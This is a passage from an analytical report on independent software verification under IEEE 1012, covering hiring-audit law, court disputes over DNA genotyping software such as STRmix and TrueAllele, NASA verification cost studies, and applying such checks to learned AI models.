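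Gerchick and colleagues would instead change the law to require employers to submit every audit to the enforcing agency, which would publish them all in one place and keep the old ones. Each audit would follow a standard format and include the tool's version number and the dates of its data. These changes would cost little and make it much easier to compare audits from one year to the next, but they would not stop employers from deciding that the law doesn't apply to them.

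Another reply is that even weak audits gave critics evidence they could use. Without the requirement that employers disclose missing demographic data, researchers could not have shown that so much was missing. The Comptroller's staff likewise found their 17 potential violations by checking companies that had published audits. But companies that published nothing attracted less scrutiny, which gave companies a reason not to publish.

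*Auditing Work* (Groves et al., 2024) draws on interviews with 16 experts and practitioners and concludes that New York's Local Law 144 failed to create an effective auditing regime. This failure counts only partly against IEEE-USA's proposal. The New York audits don't compare a tool's output with correct decisions, examine the people who use it or require repairs, so their weakness is little evidence against an audit that does all three. But the law also shows how a duty to audit can weaken when companies decide whether it covers them and the enforcing agency waits for complaints. IEEE-USA's recommendation doesn't specify payment, timing or the consequences of a bad report, so a law that copied its wording could fail in much the same way.

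## How have courts and forensic scientists answered the demand?

In criminal cases involving DNA evidence, American judges have already had to decide whether a program needs independent verification before a court relies on it. Probabilistic genotyping software computes how strongly a mixed DNA sample supports one account of its contributors over another. Most of the disputes concern TrueAllele, from the Pittsburgh company Cybergenetics, and STRmix, which public institutes in New Zealand and Australia developed together. Prosecutors have used both in murder cases. IEEE-USA counts probabilistic genotyping software as high-risk because a wrong result could help put an innocent person in prison.

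### What the software computes

A forensic laboratory examines DNA at a standard set of places on the chromosomes, called loci. At each locus a person has two variants, or alleles, one from each parent. If a bloodstain shows no more than two alleles at any locus, it probably came from one person, and an analyst can sometimes compare it with a suspect's profile by hand. A swab from a gun that three people handled is much harder to interpret. It may show five alleles at one locus and two at the next. When there is very little DNA, some alleles fail to appear, contamination adds stray ones, and the copying process creates false signals beside the real ones. The analyst often can't tell which alleles belong to the same person, or how many people contributed.

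The software tries many combinations of possible contributors and gives each a weight according to how well it would explain the measurements. It then reports a likelihood ratio:

LR = P(E | H₁) / P(E | H₂)

E is the measured profile, H₁ is the hypothesis that the suspect contributed to the sample, and H₂ is the hypothesis that an unrelated person did instead. For one contributor at one locus, a simplified version is

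LR = w(s) / Σ w(g)p(g)

Here w(g) is the weight of a genotype g (a pair of alleles), p(g) is the share of the population that has it, and s is the suspect's genotype. Suppose 4% of people have the same genotype as the suspect. If the measurements fit only that genotype, the ratio is 1/0.04, or 25. If they fit one other equally common genotype just as well, the ratio is 12.5. The program multiplies the ratios for all the loci. With 20 loci like this one, the result is about 9 × 10²⁷ in the first case and roughly a million times smaller in the second. An error in the weights that recurs at every locus can therefore change the result enormously.

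The ratio is not the probability that the suspect contributed, and it doesn't show how the DNA reached the gun. *DNA Mixture Interpretation*, NIST's review of the field (Butler, Iyer and colleagues, 2024), adds that no sample has a single true likelihood ratio, because the figure depends on the model and the analyst's assumptions. A checker therefore has no correct number to compare the output with, but can mix DNA from known people and see whether the ratios favour those who contributed.

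### The letters to NIST

NIST published a draft of that review in June 2021. The 63 comments it received (NIST, 2021) include a letter from IEEE-USA dated 18 November. In it, IEEE-USA applied its 2020 recommendation to DNA software and wrote that people should consider the software reliable only on the basis of independent verification and validation.

IEEE-USA assigned the software to the highest integrity level because it considered a wrongful conviction a catastrophic failure, but admitted that there was no consensus on the level. The argument is incomplete because the level also depends on how likely the failure is, and IEEE-USA did not estimate how often the software might contribute to a wrongful conviction.

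The letter makes a stronger case on peer review. Reviewers judge a manuscript without having the program, and IEEE-USA added that a criminal case may involve more contributors, less DNA or a newer version of the software than any published study has covered. It also objected that almost all the studies were written by employees of the developers or of laboratories that want courts to accept the software they use. It asked NIST to state in its findings that the evidence should come from technically, managerially and financially independent studies.

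Some of the letter's questions, such as whether the software systematically favours including defendants, come from *Appropriate Standards for Verification and Validation of Probabilistic Genotyping Systems* (2018), which Forensic Resources publicised. Nathaniel Adams, a systems engineer and one of its five authors, later gave evidence for the defence in two New Jersey cases. Jeanna Matthews, of IEEE-USA's AI policy committee, supported the defence in one of them as a friend of the court. The people calling for IEEE 1012 in this field are thus a fairly small group, as are the people who publish studies of the software.

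In a joint letter to NIST in July 2022, IEEE-USA and two other IEEE units extended the demand from DNA software to digital forensics in general.

### Billions of tests

The developers and laboratories answer that they have tested the software thoroughly. ESR, the New Zealand institute that helped develop STRmix, summed up the draft review as "No problems found, no solutions offered." According to ESR's *Second response to NISTIR 8351-DRAFT DNA Mixture Interpretation* (2021), NIST had identified no error in any program and no deficiency in any validation. That is a fair point, but NIST's complaint was that outsiders lacked the data needed to look for such problems.

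Forensic scientists also have their own standards. *State of New Jersey v. Paul Caneiro* (Lemieux, 2025), a ruling on whether to admit STRmix results, describes the two main ones. The first is a set of guidelines issued in 2015 by SWGDAM, a group of about 50 scientists from North American laboratories. Laboratories must follow these guidelines to receive federal funding and use the national DNA database. The second, ANSI/ASB 018, dates from 2020 and requires two kinds of validation. Developmental validation establishes what the method can do and its limits. In internal validation, each laboratory tests the software on samples from known contributors that resemble its own cases. The laboratory's technical leader decides whether the results are good enough.

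By this measure, there is a great deal of evidence. In a brief for the same case, the Monmouth County Prosecutor (2025) counted 89 American laboratory systems that had validated STRmix and were using it. The developers reported more than 9 billion comparisons between a mixture and someone who had not contributed to it, and had published over 100 million of them. One study combined the results of 31 laboratories on 2,825 mixtures. The prosecutor answered the complaint that the developers had led that study by asking, "If not them, then who?" The prosecutor said that independent research groups had not volunteered, and that a defence expert had been unable to finish reviewing the data from even one laboratory.

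In an internal validation of STRmix that the Idaho State Police sent to NIST, the laboratory made 143 mixtures with two to four contributors and compared each with the profiles of 100 known people and 200 simulated ones. The software never gave a true contributor a likelihood ratio of zero, which would have excluded them. But it gave two surprisingly high ratios to people who were not supposed to be in the sample.

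The higher one, about 1.8 × 10¹⁸, came from a labelling mistake. Someone had given one sample the name of another, and the software had correctly recognised a person whose DNA was in it. The other, about 4 million, was for someone who had not contributed to a faint four-person mixture. In its report, the laboratory treats this as a chance match and not as a limitation of the software. Under IEEE 1012, the program may well have passed verification, since it seems to have done what its designers intended. Validation is more doubtful, because a jury would have heard a figure of 4 million against someone who had not contributed to the mixture.

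In the simplified formula, the ratio averages exactly 1 over random members of the population, so at most one unrelated person in 4 million can score 4 million or higher. The Idaho laboratory made about 42,000 comparisons with non-contributors, so the chance of such a score appearing was at most about 1%. The person it wrongly included shared at least one allele with the main contributor at every locus, as a parent and child normally do. A family relationship may therefore explain the score better than chance does.

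The 9 billion tests could go well even if the program's weights were wrong, because in the simplified formula the average stays at 1 whatever weights the program assigns. The tests are good evidence that an unrelated innocent person will very rarely get a high ratio, but weak evidence about relatives or about whether the ratio for a true contributor is a thousand times too high.

### What NIST concluded in 2024

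Butler and colleagues did not adopt IEEE-USA's wording in NIST's final review, published in December 2024. In their finding on evidence, they call for detailed data from validation experiments, proficiency tests and comparisons between laboratories, but do not require independent people to produce the data. None of the review's 22 key findings concerns IEEE 1012 or checking source code.

Butler and colleagues were closer to IEEE-USA on access to the evidence. In the draft, they found that there was not enough public data to assess reliability independently, and NIST quoted this finding when it announced the draft. In the final version, they found that the public data lack the necessary detail, such as test conditions and protocols. Several laboratories had invited NIST to look at their validation studies in private. Butler and colleagues declined because the public would then have to trust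 NIST's authors instead of the laboratories. They encouraged the profession to set minimum requirements for validation data and to publish them.

They also considered probabilistic genotyping the best available tool for identifying contributors to a mixture, provided that tests on known samples of similar complexity support its use in the case. They had originally hoped to rate the reliability of mixture interpretation in general, but concluded that this was not feasible for the software's ratios, even with better public data, largely because there is no true ratio to measure against. This counts against part of IEEE-USA's demand as well as the developers' confidence. An independent verifier could show that a program meets its specification and works on certain kinds of sample, but could not declare it reliable for every case. IEEE-USA accepted this in its letter, comparing DNA software to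 mobile phones, which people rightly consider reliable although they fail in tunnels.

### Which experts count?

US courts mainly use two tests to screen scientific evidence. Under *Frye*, a 1923 federal decision, the judge asks whether the relevant scientific field generally accepts the method. Under *Daubert*, a 1993 Supreme Court decision, the judge decides whether the method is reliable. The judge considers whether the method can be tested, whether it has been peer reviewed and published, how often it produces errors, what standards govern its use, and how widely the field accepts it. Federal courts follow *Daubert*, and states choose their own test. In 2023, New Jersey's Supreme Court replaced *Frye* with factors like those in *Daubert* for criminal cases.

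Under either test, a lot depends on which field the judge considers relevant. If the field includes software engineers, a lawyer can argue that they expect independent verification of critical programs. If it includes only forensic DNA scientists, the lawyer has to argue from those scientists' own guidelines.

In *State v. Chun* (2008), New Jersey's Supreme Court ordered the maker of the Alcotest 7110 breathalyser to disclose its source code for independent review. A defence expert reported thousands of programming errors. The court was satisfied that the review had exposed the errors and that they were unlikely to produce inaccurate results. It refused to require the code to follow any particular programming standard because it saw no evidence that the shortcomings were more than "stylistic, theoretical challenges". Defendants have since cited *Chun* because outsiders found the errors only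 once they had the code, and prosecutors have cited it because the court admitted the results without requiring compliance with a standard.

*Gissantaner*, the first important federal dispute over STRmix, concerned a gun. In 2019 a federal judge in Michigan excluded the STRmix result. *MI federal judge disallows testimony about DNA mixture interpretation* (Olson, 2019) notes that the relevant person had contributed only 7% of the DNA. A panel of presidential science advisers had concluded in 2016 that published studies supported some programs for mixtures of three people if the smallest contributor supplied at least 20%. In 2021 the Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that STRmix was reliable under *Daubert*. It accepted that scientists can test such a program by giving it mixtures of known DNA and counting the false results, and it did not require anyone to verify the code independently.

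The Appellate Division of the Superior Court of New Jersey took a different approach in *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (February 2021). Prosecutors had relied on TrueAllele to connect the defendant with a revolver and a ski mask after a fatal shooting. The founder of Cybergenetics testified for two days. Before cross-examining him, the defence asked for the source code and development records, and the trial judge refused.

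The appeals court reversed that decision. It treated computer science as one of the relevant fields, so the defence was entitled to investigate whether the program worked as intended. A defendant who shows a particular need can see the source code under a protective order, along with the requirements, design documents, test records, bug reports and change logs. A verifier needs much the same documents under IEEE 1012. The judges noted that the presidential advisers had called for independent groups to check whether each program correctly implements its method, and that nobody had done this for TrueAllele. They did not require independent verification before the evidence could be admitted, and did not decide whether TrueAllele was reliable.

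The Appellate Division supported its decision with the history of two other programs. After a federal judge unsealed the code of New York City's Forensic Statistical Tool, which prosecutors had used in thousands of cases, reviewers concluded in 2017 that it did not work as intended, and the city stopped using it. The judges also wrote that access to STRmix's code had led analysts to discover misleading errors in 2015. The Monmouth prosecutor disputes that account and accuses a defence expert of misrepresenting a newspaper article. At the *Caneiro* hearing, the developer of STRmix acknowledged 15 coding errors but testified that he had no evidence that any of them had ever produced a large false inclusion.

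### The argument over IEEE 1012 in *Caneiro*

Paul Caneiro was charged with murdering a couple and their two children in New Jersey in 2018. Two laboratories had used different versions of STRmix on the evidence, and the defence asked the court to exclude the results. The hearing took twelve days, and lawyers on both sides argued about software standards.

In *Proposed Findings of Fact and Conclusions of Law*, Lerer (2025) argued for the defence that STRmix is safety-critical, so independent testers must verify and validate it against detailed requirements. She said that nobody had done so, and that neither tests on samples of known origin nor partial compliance was a substitute. Lerer, who had also argued *Pickett*, made a second argument that did not depend on IEEE 1012. She said that Bode, the private laboratory, had not validated the software on samples in which the smallest contributor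 supplied less than 5% of the DNA, or on samples from relatives. The victims were a family, and relatives share many alleles.

The prosecutor replied that "STRmix works", and that most of the defence experts had never even tried it.

The two sides were fairly close on the integrity level. The defence wanted level 4. John Buckleton, who created STRmix, testified that it could be treated as safety-critical, somewhere between levels 3 and 4, and that he was willing to do the work required. Even at level 3, checkers run their own tests, so checking STRmix at the level he suggested would involve far more than reviewing published studies.

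Judge Lemieux admitted the evidence in March 2025. He agreed that computer science was relevant alongside forensic DNA analysis, but thought that "software engineering" was too broad. Much of it, he wrote, concerns making a product that sells, and a programmer in a college dormitory can write reliable software without a requirements document. He saw a great difference between software that experts think should be safety-critical and software that is, and found no evidence that any regulation or standard had ever required people to treat STRmix as such. He therefore looked for standards that deal with testing. From recommendations that forensic geneticists published in 2016, he drew the following:

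- The underlying method is valid and public, and others can reproduce it outside the software.
- The developer makes verification and validation data available.
- The developer tests and documents every version.
- The developer discloses bugs and corrections.

Those recommendations incorporate parts of IEEE 1012 by reference, so the judge indirectly accepted some of the standard. He left out the requirement that someone other than the developer do the verification and validation.

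Lemieux's reasoning about safety-critical software is weak as engineering, because a failure is no less serious when regulators have said nothing about the software. If courts wait for a regulation before expecting verification, developers have little reason to start. But a judge has to decide whether a jury may hear the evidence, and evidence can meet that standard even if the engineers did not follow the best procedure. Lemieux also reasonably complained that the defence's computer scientists had called a comprehensive review essential, read the supporting documents and found them lacking, and then "gone no further". The ruling is an unpublished trial court decision, so other judges need not follow it.

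### "Reliable enough"

The most authoritative recent decision on TrueAllele is *United States of America v. Hunter Ryan Anderson* (Bove, 2026), from the federal appeals court for the Third Circuit. Police had found a gun in a bag with Anderson's identity papers. The state laboratory could not say whether his DNA was on the gun, but TrueAllele produced a ratio of 11.5 trillion. Anderson pleaded guilty but kept the right to appeal. On 26 March 2026, three judges held that the program was "reliable enough" for a federal trial and that the prosecution did not have to disclose its source code.

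Bove called the request for the code a "fishing expedition", reasoning that the code only puts the algorithm into a programming language and that the defence already had the algorithm. The defence had also received a log of code changes, test records, the use of a computer running TrueAllele, and about 27,000 other DNA profiles. It could have used these to try to show that the program gives false results.

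In the notation that Sion and April borrowed, the algorithm is part of the specification, S, and the code is the program, P. This reasoning has a gap because someone who reads only the algorithm cannot tell whether the program satisfies the specification (P ⊨ S), which is what verification checks. Tests on known samples can expose a mismatch only if they include the unusual samples that trigger it.

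Cybergenetics had also analysed the same DNA data with five programs from other developers and got similar ratios. This is good evidence against a coding error peculiar to TrueAllele, but weaker evidence against a mistake common to all the programs, such as a wrong assumption about the number of contributors. The programs that Knight and Leveson's students wrote separately also tended to fail on the same hard inputs.

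The court's treatment of error rates is less convincing. The court relied partly on a false-positive rate of 0.005% from a 2014 study that the founder of Cybergenetics conducted with Virginia's forensic laboratory. He also estimated the chance of error in Anderson's case at about one in 146 trillion. That estimate can cover only coincidental matches under the program's own model. In Idaho, a single wrong label led to a ratio of more than a quintillion for someone who, according to the laboratory's records, was not in the sample. One mistake among 143 samples does not establish a general rate, but human mistakes are far more common than one in 146 trillion.

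The Third Circuit looked to forensic science for the relevant standards and endorsed the analysis of the trial judge, Brann, who had found in 2023 that TrueAllele met them. Bove also looked for general acceptance in the field of DNA evidence interpretation, whereas the New Jersey judges in *Pickett* had included computer science among the relevant fields. The defence raised software engineering, citing an expert's estimate that programs average six errors per thousand lines of code. But it did not connect that average with any fault in TrueAllele, even though its experts had seen the source code in another case.

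Cybergenetics' *Appellate Decisions* (2026) reports more than fifty rulings that admitted TrueAllele and nine appeals that upheld its reliability. *Pickett* is not one of the nine because it concerned disclosure. STRmix has a similar record, and in a New York case Judge Gopee refused even to hold a *Frye* hearing on a motion filed in August 2025. These rulings are not independent. Judges cite earlier decisions, and Lemieux noted that many of his witnesses had also featured in the major cases elsewhere. The number of rulings shows that courts accept the software, but it adds little to the scientific evidence each court heard.

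### Trade secrets and protective orders

A company that has spent years writing a program has a real interest in keeping its code from competitors. An expert who reads the code for one defendant might later work for a rival, and a leak would be impossible to reverse. Bove answered the demand for access by arguing that *Daubert* is not a way to obtain documents, and that other rules already require prosecutors to disclose evidence that helps the defence. However, those rules apply mainly to what the prosecution has, which may never have included the company's code.

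In *Pickett*, the Appellate Division answered the trade-secret objection with a protective order. The judges reasoned that trade-secret law exists to stop competitors from stealing commercial information, and that a murder defendant is not a competitor. Experience so far supports them. Defence experts have reviewed the code of STRmix in several cases, including *Caneiro*, and the prosecutor described it in a brief as the predominant program of its kind in the United States. Some other genotyping programs have openly available code. The trade-secret objection seems to justify restricting who sees the code, but not withholding it altogether.

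But a protective order may prevent an expert who finds a fault from telling the next defendant or the laboratories that use the program. The public reports that IEEE-USA wants from government bodies would help, because they could describe the tests and the faults without reproducing the code.

### Why a defence expert is not a verifier

An expert who reviews the code for a defendant can find serious errors, as the reviewers of New York City's program did. But Lerer argued in *Caneiro* that a criminal defendant's review could never replicate independent verification, and IEEE 1012 supports her argument.

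The expert arrives years after the developer made the main decisions, too late to question the requirements. If the developer never wrote detailed requirements, the expert has nothing to trace the code back to. The court and the company settle how long the review lasts, where it takes place and which tools the expert may use, whereas a verifier with managerial independence would decide what to examine. Because the expert works for the defence, a prosecutor can dismiss any criticism as partisan, just as the defence dismisses studies by the developers.

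There is also too much code to read. At the average of six errors per thousand lines, a program with 100,000 lines would contain about 600 errors, most of them harmless. An expert who read 100 lines an hour would need 1,000 hours to read it once, and would then have to test whether any of the errors could change a likelihood ratio. Few defendants can pay for that, and a public defender who did would have to start again when the laboratory moved to a new version.

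In *Anderson* and *Caneiro*, the judges gave weight to the defence's failure to show that the software was faulty. This is natural in a trial, where each side presents its own evidence, but in practice it shifts verification onto the people least able to do it. In *Probabilistic DNA*, a presentation on putting this software into use, Matthews would have the vendor show that an independent party has completed the verification, so that lawyers in each case could concentrate on what is particular to it. She would still give defendants equal access to run their own tests, and would allow vendors time to comply. Her proposal would have left the court in *Caneiro* with Lerer's second argument, about very small contributions and related victims. A general verification of STRmix could not have settled that argument, because the answer depends on whether each laboratory had tested samples like the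 ones in the case.

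## Does independent verification find enough faults to justify its cost?

Engineers have rarely measured what independent verification achieves, and most of the measurements come from NASA software. Verifiers have found dangerous faults that developers missed. The evidence that they save money is weaker, and the two trials that compared projects with and without independent verifiers had opposite results.

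### Two trials with opposite results

From 1979 to 1981, the Software Engineering Laboratory at NASA's Goddard Space Flight Center added independent checkers to two projects and compared them with two similar projects from the year before. All four produced ground-support software for satellites. Page reported the results in *Methodology Evaluation*, using data up to November 1981. The laboratory's projects averaged 57,000 lines of new code and eight staff-years of work.

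The checkers verified the requirements and design and ran their own system tests. They reported everything they found but did not fix any of it. Their work added 16 to 18% to the development effort. They worked for the same contractor as the developers, though in a different part of the company, so their independence was only partial under IEEE 1012. Page also worked for that contractor.

The checkers seem to have helped with requirements, but most other measures hardly changed. Among errors found after coding began, the share caused by faulty requirements was 84 to 90% lower than in the earlier projects. The laboratory kept no formal record of errors found during design, so Page had to infer that the checkers had caught the missing requirements errors at that stage.

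| Measure | Earlier projects | Projects with checkers |
|---|---|---|
| Share of all errors found after acceptance testing began | 18.2% and 23.0% | 15.6% and 17.5% |
| Share of design errors that involved several components | 23% and 18% | 26% and 23% |
| Relative effort to correct an error found after acceptance testing began | 2.78 and 2.76 | 2.88 and 2.76 |

Both independently verified projects also had more errors per thousand lines in operation than the laboratory's average of 0.5 to 0.6, although they had been running for only five or six months.

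The checked projects cost about 85% more per line than the two earlier ones. This probably overstates the cost of checking, because the earlier projects were unusually cheap. Compared with the laboratory's average, the checked projects cost roughly 50% more. The checkers' own time made up about 40% of that extra cost. The rest came from the developers, who needed about 30% more effort than average, partly because they had to deal with the checkers. Page had expected those dealings to cost 10%.

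Page called the trial "a management headache" but admitted that the team had made many mistakes on its first attempt. The published paper, *A practical experience with independent verification and validation*, concludes that the method improved neither the process nor the product in these cases. Two projects with independent checking and two without are too few to settle the matter, and the checked projects may have been harder. Conditions were also poor, because developers and checkers both needed computers that satellite operators could take back at any moment, and they lost 20 to 40% of their scheduled sessions to hardware failures and launch delays.

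*Adding Value to the Software Development Process* (Arthur, Groener, Hayhurst and colleagues, 1998) reports the opposite result. NASA's Langley Research Center funded the study, which *An Assessment of SEES Based on Operational Experiences* (Arthur and Groener, 1997) dates to autumn 1995. Two groups developed a product from the same requirements, but only one had independent checkers. That group found faults earlier, spent significantly less time removing each one, and produced a more robust system.

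In *Verification and Validation Without Independence*, Arthur and Nance (2000) report that the group with independent checking found errors a full phase of development earlier and needed half as much effort to remove them. The other group also verified and validated its work, but not independently, so this comparison tests the effect of independence more directly than Goddard's does.

However, the trial had only one group on each side, so a statistical test on hundreds of faults can show that the groups differed, but not whether the checkers caused the difference or one group was better at the job. Halving the repair effort also saves money overall only if it saves more than the checkers' wages. Arthur, who took part in the trial, is a committed advocate of independent verification, and the 2000 paper's subtitle calls verification without independence "a recipe for failure".

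### What verifiers found on the Space Shuttle

The longest record comes from the Space Shuttle's flight software. According to the NASA Office of Inspector General's *NASA's Independent Verification and Validation Program* (2014), NASA set up its verification programme after the *Challenger* accident of 1986. Two years later, the National Research Council learned that the software's developer had also verified it, and recommended that someone else do the verification.

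In *Defect evolution in a product line environment*, Zelkowitz and Rus (2004) analysed the 777 issue reports that the outside verifiers filed between 1988 and mid-1999. The verifiers worked beside the developers but had their own budget and reported separately to NASA. They mostly evaluated the developers' tests and seldom ran their own, whereas the 2004 edition of IEEE 1012 requires verifiers to run their own tests at levels 3 and 4.

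Most of the reports (613) concerned matters the crew would never notice, such as typing errors in documents or poor programming style. Of the 164 more serious ones, 84 led to no change in the software, often because the code was right but its description was unclear. The other 80 led to a change or a proposal for one. Zelkowitz and Rus count 13 of these as possible defects that could have endangered a mission. The developer's tests had missed five of the 13, and the verifiers found them only after the developer had released the software to NASA.

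The developers found far more faults than the verifiers did. Over ten releases, the developer of the main flight system recorded 886 defects early in the work and 209 later. The verifiers filed 24 serious reports early and 27 later. The comparison is rough because not every report was a defect, but it suggests that the verifiers added about 3% to the early total and 13% to the later one, after the easy faults had gone.

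Nine faults of the most severe grade flew on Shuttle missions in software from before 1988. Only one flew in later software, in a part of the code that never ran. This is encouraging, but there was no comparison group. NASA may have improved its software in other ways after *Challenger*, and there had been less time to discover faults in the newer releases. NASA's verification centre also funded part of the research.

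The verifiers cost $3 million to $3.5 million a year in the last three years of the period, about 3% of the budget for developing and assuring the software. At $3.25 million a year, all eleven years would have cost about $36 million. That is $450,000 for each issue that led to a change, or $2.75 million for each of the 13 dangerous ones, which NASA would surely have paid to avoid losing a Shuttle and its crew.

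A smaller study shows how much verifiers depend on documents. In *A Case Study of IV&V Cost Effectiveness*, Neal, McCaugherty and colleagues (1997) classified 695 errors that verifiers had found in software for updating the Shuttle's flight data on launch day. The verifiers found 88% of these errors before coding in the five components with a full set of requirements and design documents, compared with 25% in the four components without a full set.

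Neal and colleagues concluded that verification had reduced costs, but they had no cost data and took their estimates of the savings from other studies. They also had no record of how serious the errors were or how many the developers had found themselves. McCaugherty worked for the company that did the verification. The study is therefore better evidence about when verifiers find errors than about whether they justify their cost.

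### When does a check pay for itself?

Let q be the chance that a program contains a fault that would cause a serious failure, and d the chance that the developer would find it in time without help. If the developer misses it, an independent verifier finds it with probability v. The failure would cost L and the check costs C. Leaving aside any savings on repairs, the check is worth buying if

q(1 − d)vL > C

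Suppose the benefits program costs $2 million to develop and an independent check adds 15%, or $300,000. Suppose also that the chance of a serious fault is 50% and that the verifier finds half of the faults the developer misses.

| Chance that the developer finds the fault anyway | Chance that the check prevents a failure | Smallest loss that justifies the check |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 12.5% | $2.4 million |
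| 80% | 5% | $6 million |
| 95% | 1.25% | $24 million |

Independent verification is much harder to justify when the developer is good. The real effect is probably stronger than in the table, because the remaining faults are the hard ones, and separate teams tend to miss the same hard faults. Verification can still be worth its cost if the potential loss is large enough. For a satellite worth $500 million, even a 1.25% chance of preventing its loss is worth $6.25 million.

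The result is less clear for the benefits program. Suppose the wrong income rule costs 500 families $3,000 each per year, or $1.5 million a year. If nobody notices for four years, the loss is $6 million and the check just pays for itself in the middle row. If an audit finds the fault after one year, the check doesn't pay for itself in any row. A yearly audit could therefore be better value than a check before launch, provided the agency can repay the families. However, the agency can't give back a lost home, and counting such harm would raise L considerably.

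The agency may also weigh the costs and benefits differently, because it pays for the check while the families bear the loss. Every wrongful refusal saves the agency money, so an agency that looked only at its own budget would never pay to prevent one. This is a better argument for requiring verification by law than any claim that verification pays for itself.

Such claims depend heavily on what would have happened without the verifiers. In 2006, NASA's verification programme reported a benefit of $1.6 billion from $19 million of spending, a return of 83 to 1. *Rocket science and big money*, a post on the discussion site LessWrong, explains where the ratio came from. NASA assumed that a fault costs 200 times as much to fix in operation as during the requirements phase. It multiplied the 794 issues that verifiers had found in that phase by 200, added smaller products for later phases, and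 divided the sum by the total of 2,239 issues.

This method assumes that nobody else would have found any of the faults before the system was in use, so d is zero. If the developers would have caught the faults one phase later, the same method gives a ratio below 3 to 1. NASA also multiplied the ratio by what it had spent on finding faults, although the 200-fold increase is in the cost of fixing them. The post is right that the $1.6 billion has no sound basis, but that doesn't mean the true benefit was small.

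In Goddard's four projects, correcting an error in operation took about 7 to 10 times the effort of correcting one found during coding. Arthur and Nance cite a 1981 study by Radatz, who estimated that verification saves an amount equal to 92 to 180% of its cost if it starts with the requirements, but only 20 to 28% if it starts at coding. An agency that hires a verifier to examine a finished product should expect little of this saving.

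### How NASA decides what to check

IEEE-USA responds to worries about cost by saying that only the highest-risk systems would need independent verification. NASA follows much the same principle but still can't fund every project it selects. Its chief engineer's office asks every NASA centre which software it is developing, then selects the projects where failure is most likely and would have the worst consequences. A board of advisers recommends which of those to fund.

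For the 2014 financial year, NASA selected 17 projects for independent verification and funded it for 13, including the James Webb Space Telescope and the International Space Station. The original budget would have covered only nine, but Congress added $7.8 million. The four projects left unfunded had to accept the risk or reduce it in some other way.

The inspector general reports that in 2009 NASA identified the software of a relay satellite, TDRS-K, as a candidate for independent verification but had no money for it. The project's managers arranged extra checks by people who had not developed the software but who lacked managerial and financial independence. After launch, the software let noise from a gyroscope interfere with the satellite's operation, and controllers had to send up a correction. The inspector general acknowledged that independent verifiers might not have found the fault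 either. The satellite's risk database contained no record of the problem, so other projects could not easily learn from it.

A third of the programme's $37.5 million in 2013 went on running the programme and its buildings. Over twenty years NASA had paid $82.8 million to operate and maintain a building it did not own and, according to the inspector general, had no legal duty to maintain. That included nearly $1 million to replace the roof. Estimates of verification costs should include such overheads, but estimates based on a percentage of development effort leave them out.

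Selection by risk also requires a complete list of systems. The inspector general found in an earlier audit, summarised in SpaceRef's *Independent Verification and Validation of Software* (2003), that NASA had not given its verification programme such a list. Later rules, set out in NASA's *Software Independent Verification and Validation*, leave less to judgement. They require verification for every project in the agency's top category, for second-category projects with payloads in either of two risk classes, and for any other project that a mission directorate selects.

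NASA still publishes little about results. NASA's *Economic Output, Education, and More* reports that in the 2022 financial year the programme identified, mitigated and closed 26 high-priority risks affecting 15 projects. This count doesn't show how many of those risks the developers would have dealt with anyway.

### Small firms, delay and the supply of verifiers

Verification costs small projects proportionally more. Arthur and Nance cite an estimate by Lewis that it adds 10 to 18% to development costs, with lower percentages for larger projects. After the Goddard trial, Page thought verification would be worth its cost only for ground software that took at least about 10 to 12 staff-years of effort, or 5 to 6 for flight software that had to be more reliable. These thresholds were a judgement after one disappointing trial, but a start-up's product could easily fall below them.

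Matthews and colleagues insist that neither the organisation's size nor its development method should matter, because IEEE 1012 concerns only whether the system is fit for its purpose. They are right about the harm, since a program written by five people can refuse as many applicants as one written by five hundred. Page's thresholds, however, concern whether verification saves the project itself money. A law can reasonably require a check that costs the developer more than it saves, but legislators should then either expect some small suppliers to leave the market or pay for part of the work.

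Arthur and Nance respond to fears of delay by arguing that unclear requirements are a leading cause of late projects and that verifiers help clarify them. This is plausible, and in both trials independent checking seems to have found errors sooner. But Arthur and Nance report no measurements of when projects finished, and at Goddard the checkers slowed the developers down.

Delay can do harm if the new system is better than what it replaces. Suppose the benefits program would prevent 100 wrongful refusals a month compared with unaided caseworkers, and the check postpones its launch by three months. The delay would result in 300 wrongful refusals that the program would have prevented. In the middle row of the table, the check has a 5% chance of preventing 500 a year for four years, so it prevents 100 on average. The agency would do better to launch on time, or to have the verifiers work alongside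 the developers so that the check doesn't delay the launch. Avoiding delay is harder for a supplier that releases a new version every month, since verifiers must repeat any tasks that each change affects.

Independent verification also requires enough people to do it. In May 2014, NASA's programme had 273 staff, most of them contractors, or about 21 for each of the 13 projects it funded. If a law covered 1,000 AI systems and each needed 21 people, the work would take 21,000. Most systems are simpler than a space telescope and would need far fewer, but even a tenth of that number, 2,100, would be more than seven times the staff of NASA's programme. Restricting the duty to the highest risks would reduce demand, but there might still be too few verifiers, as NASA's four unfunded projects illustrate. A law would have to state whether a system with no available verifier must wait or may go ahead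 with a record of the risk.

### From spacecraft to AI

These results apply best to the conventional parts of an AI system, such as the link to payroll records or a written income rule. Verifiers can trace those parts to requirements much as they did for the Shuttle. Finding mistakes in the requirements early is the benefit that the studies support most consistently, and it should also be available to any developer who writes requirements down.

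They carry over less well to a learned model, because a verifier can't find the rule it applies in a written design or code. The closest parallel in NASA's record may be the components that lacked documents, where verifiers found most of their errors late. NASA also has more reason to act on a verifier's report than a company whose system harms strangers, because NASA would lose its own spacecraft.

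The studies also date from the 1980s and 1990s. Developers' own tools have improved since then, which probably raises d and lowers the value of a second team. AI may make the second team cheaper, but Sion and April tested their AI verifiers only on small conventional programs with planted faults.

None of this work measures how many faults independent verifiers find in learned models, what finding them costs, or how many the developers would have found anyway. Matthews and colleagues cite no such measurement in their case for IEEE 1012, and Kim and colleagues counted neither faults nor savings in their trial of outside assurance. Anyone applying the formula above to AI therefore has to guess q, d and v. The case for a check is strongest where L is so large that these guesses hardly matter.

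## Can the standard be applied to systems that learn from data?

The NASA studies concern programs that people wrote line by line. The developer of a learned model chooses data and a training method, and the method sets the numbers, called weights, that determine how the model responds. *Information technology*, a proposal from the international standards bodies ISO and IEC for a document on checking AI, warns that traditional verification and validation "cannot be directly utilized for AI systems", because these systems handle too many features and too much data for conventional checks.

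Suppose the benefits supplier replaces its written rule with a neural network trained on 200,000 past applications and the caseworkers' decisions on them. A verifier can still apply much of IEEE 1012 to the network, but will need different materials, and some results will be weaker.

### Writing requirements for a learned model

The supplier of a learned model may have written very few requirements to verify it against. There may be only the training data and a target score, such as agreeing with caseworkers on 95% of applications not used in training. A verifier can check that score in an afternoon, but meeting the target shows little. If seasonal workers file 5% of applications, a network could disagree with caseworkers on all of those and still meet the target by agreeing on the rest.

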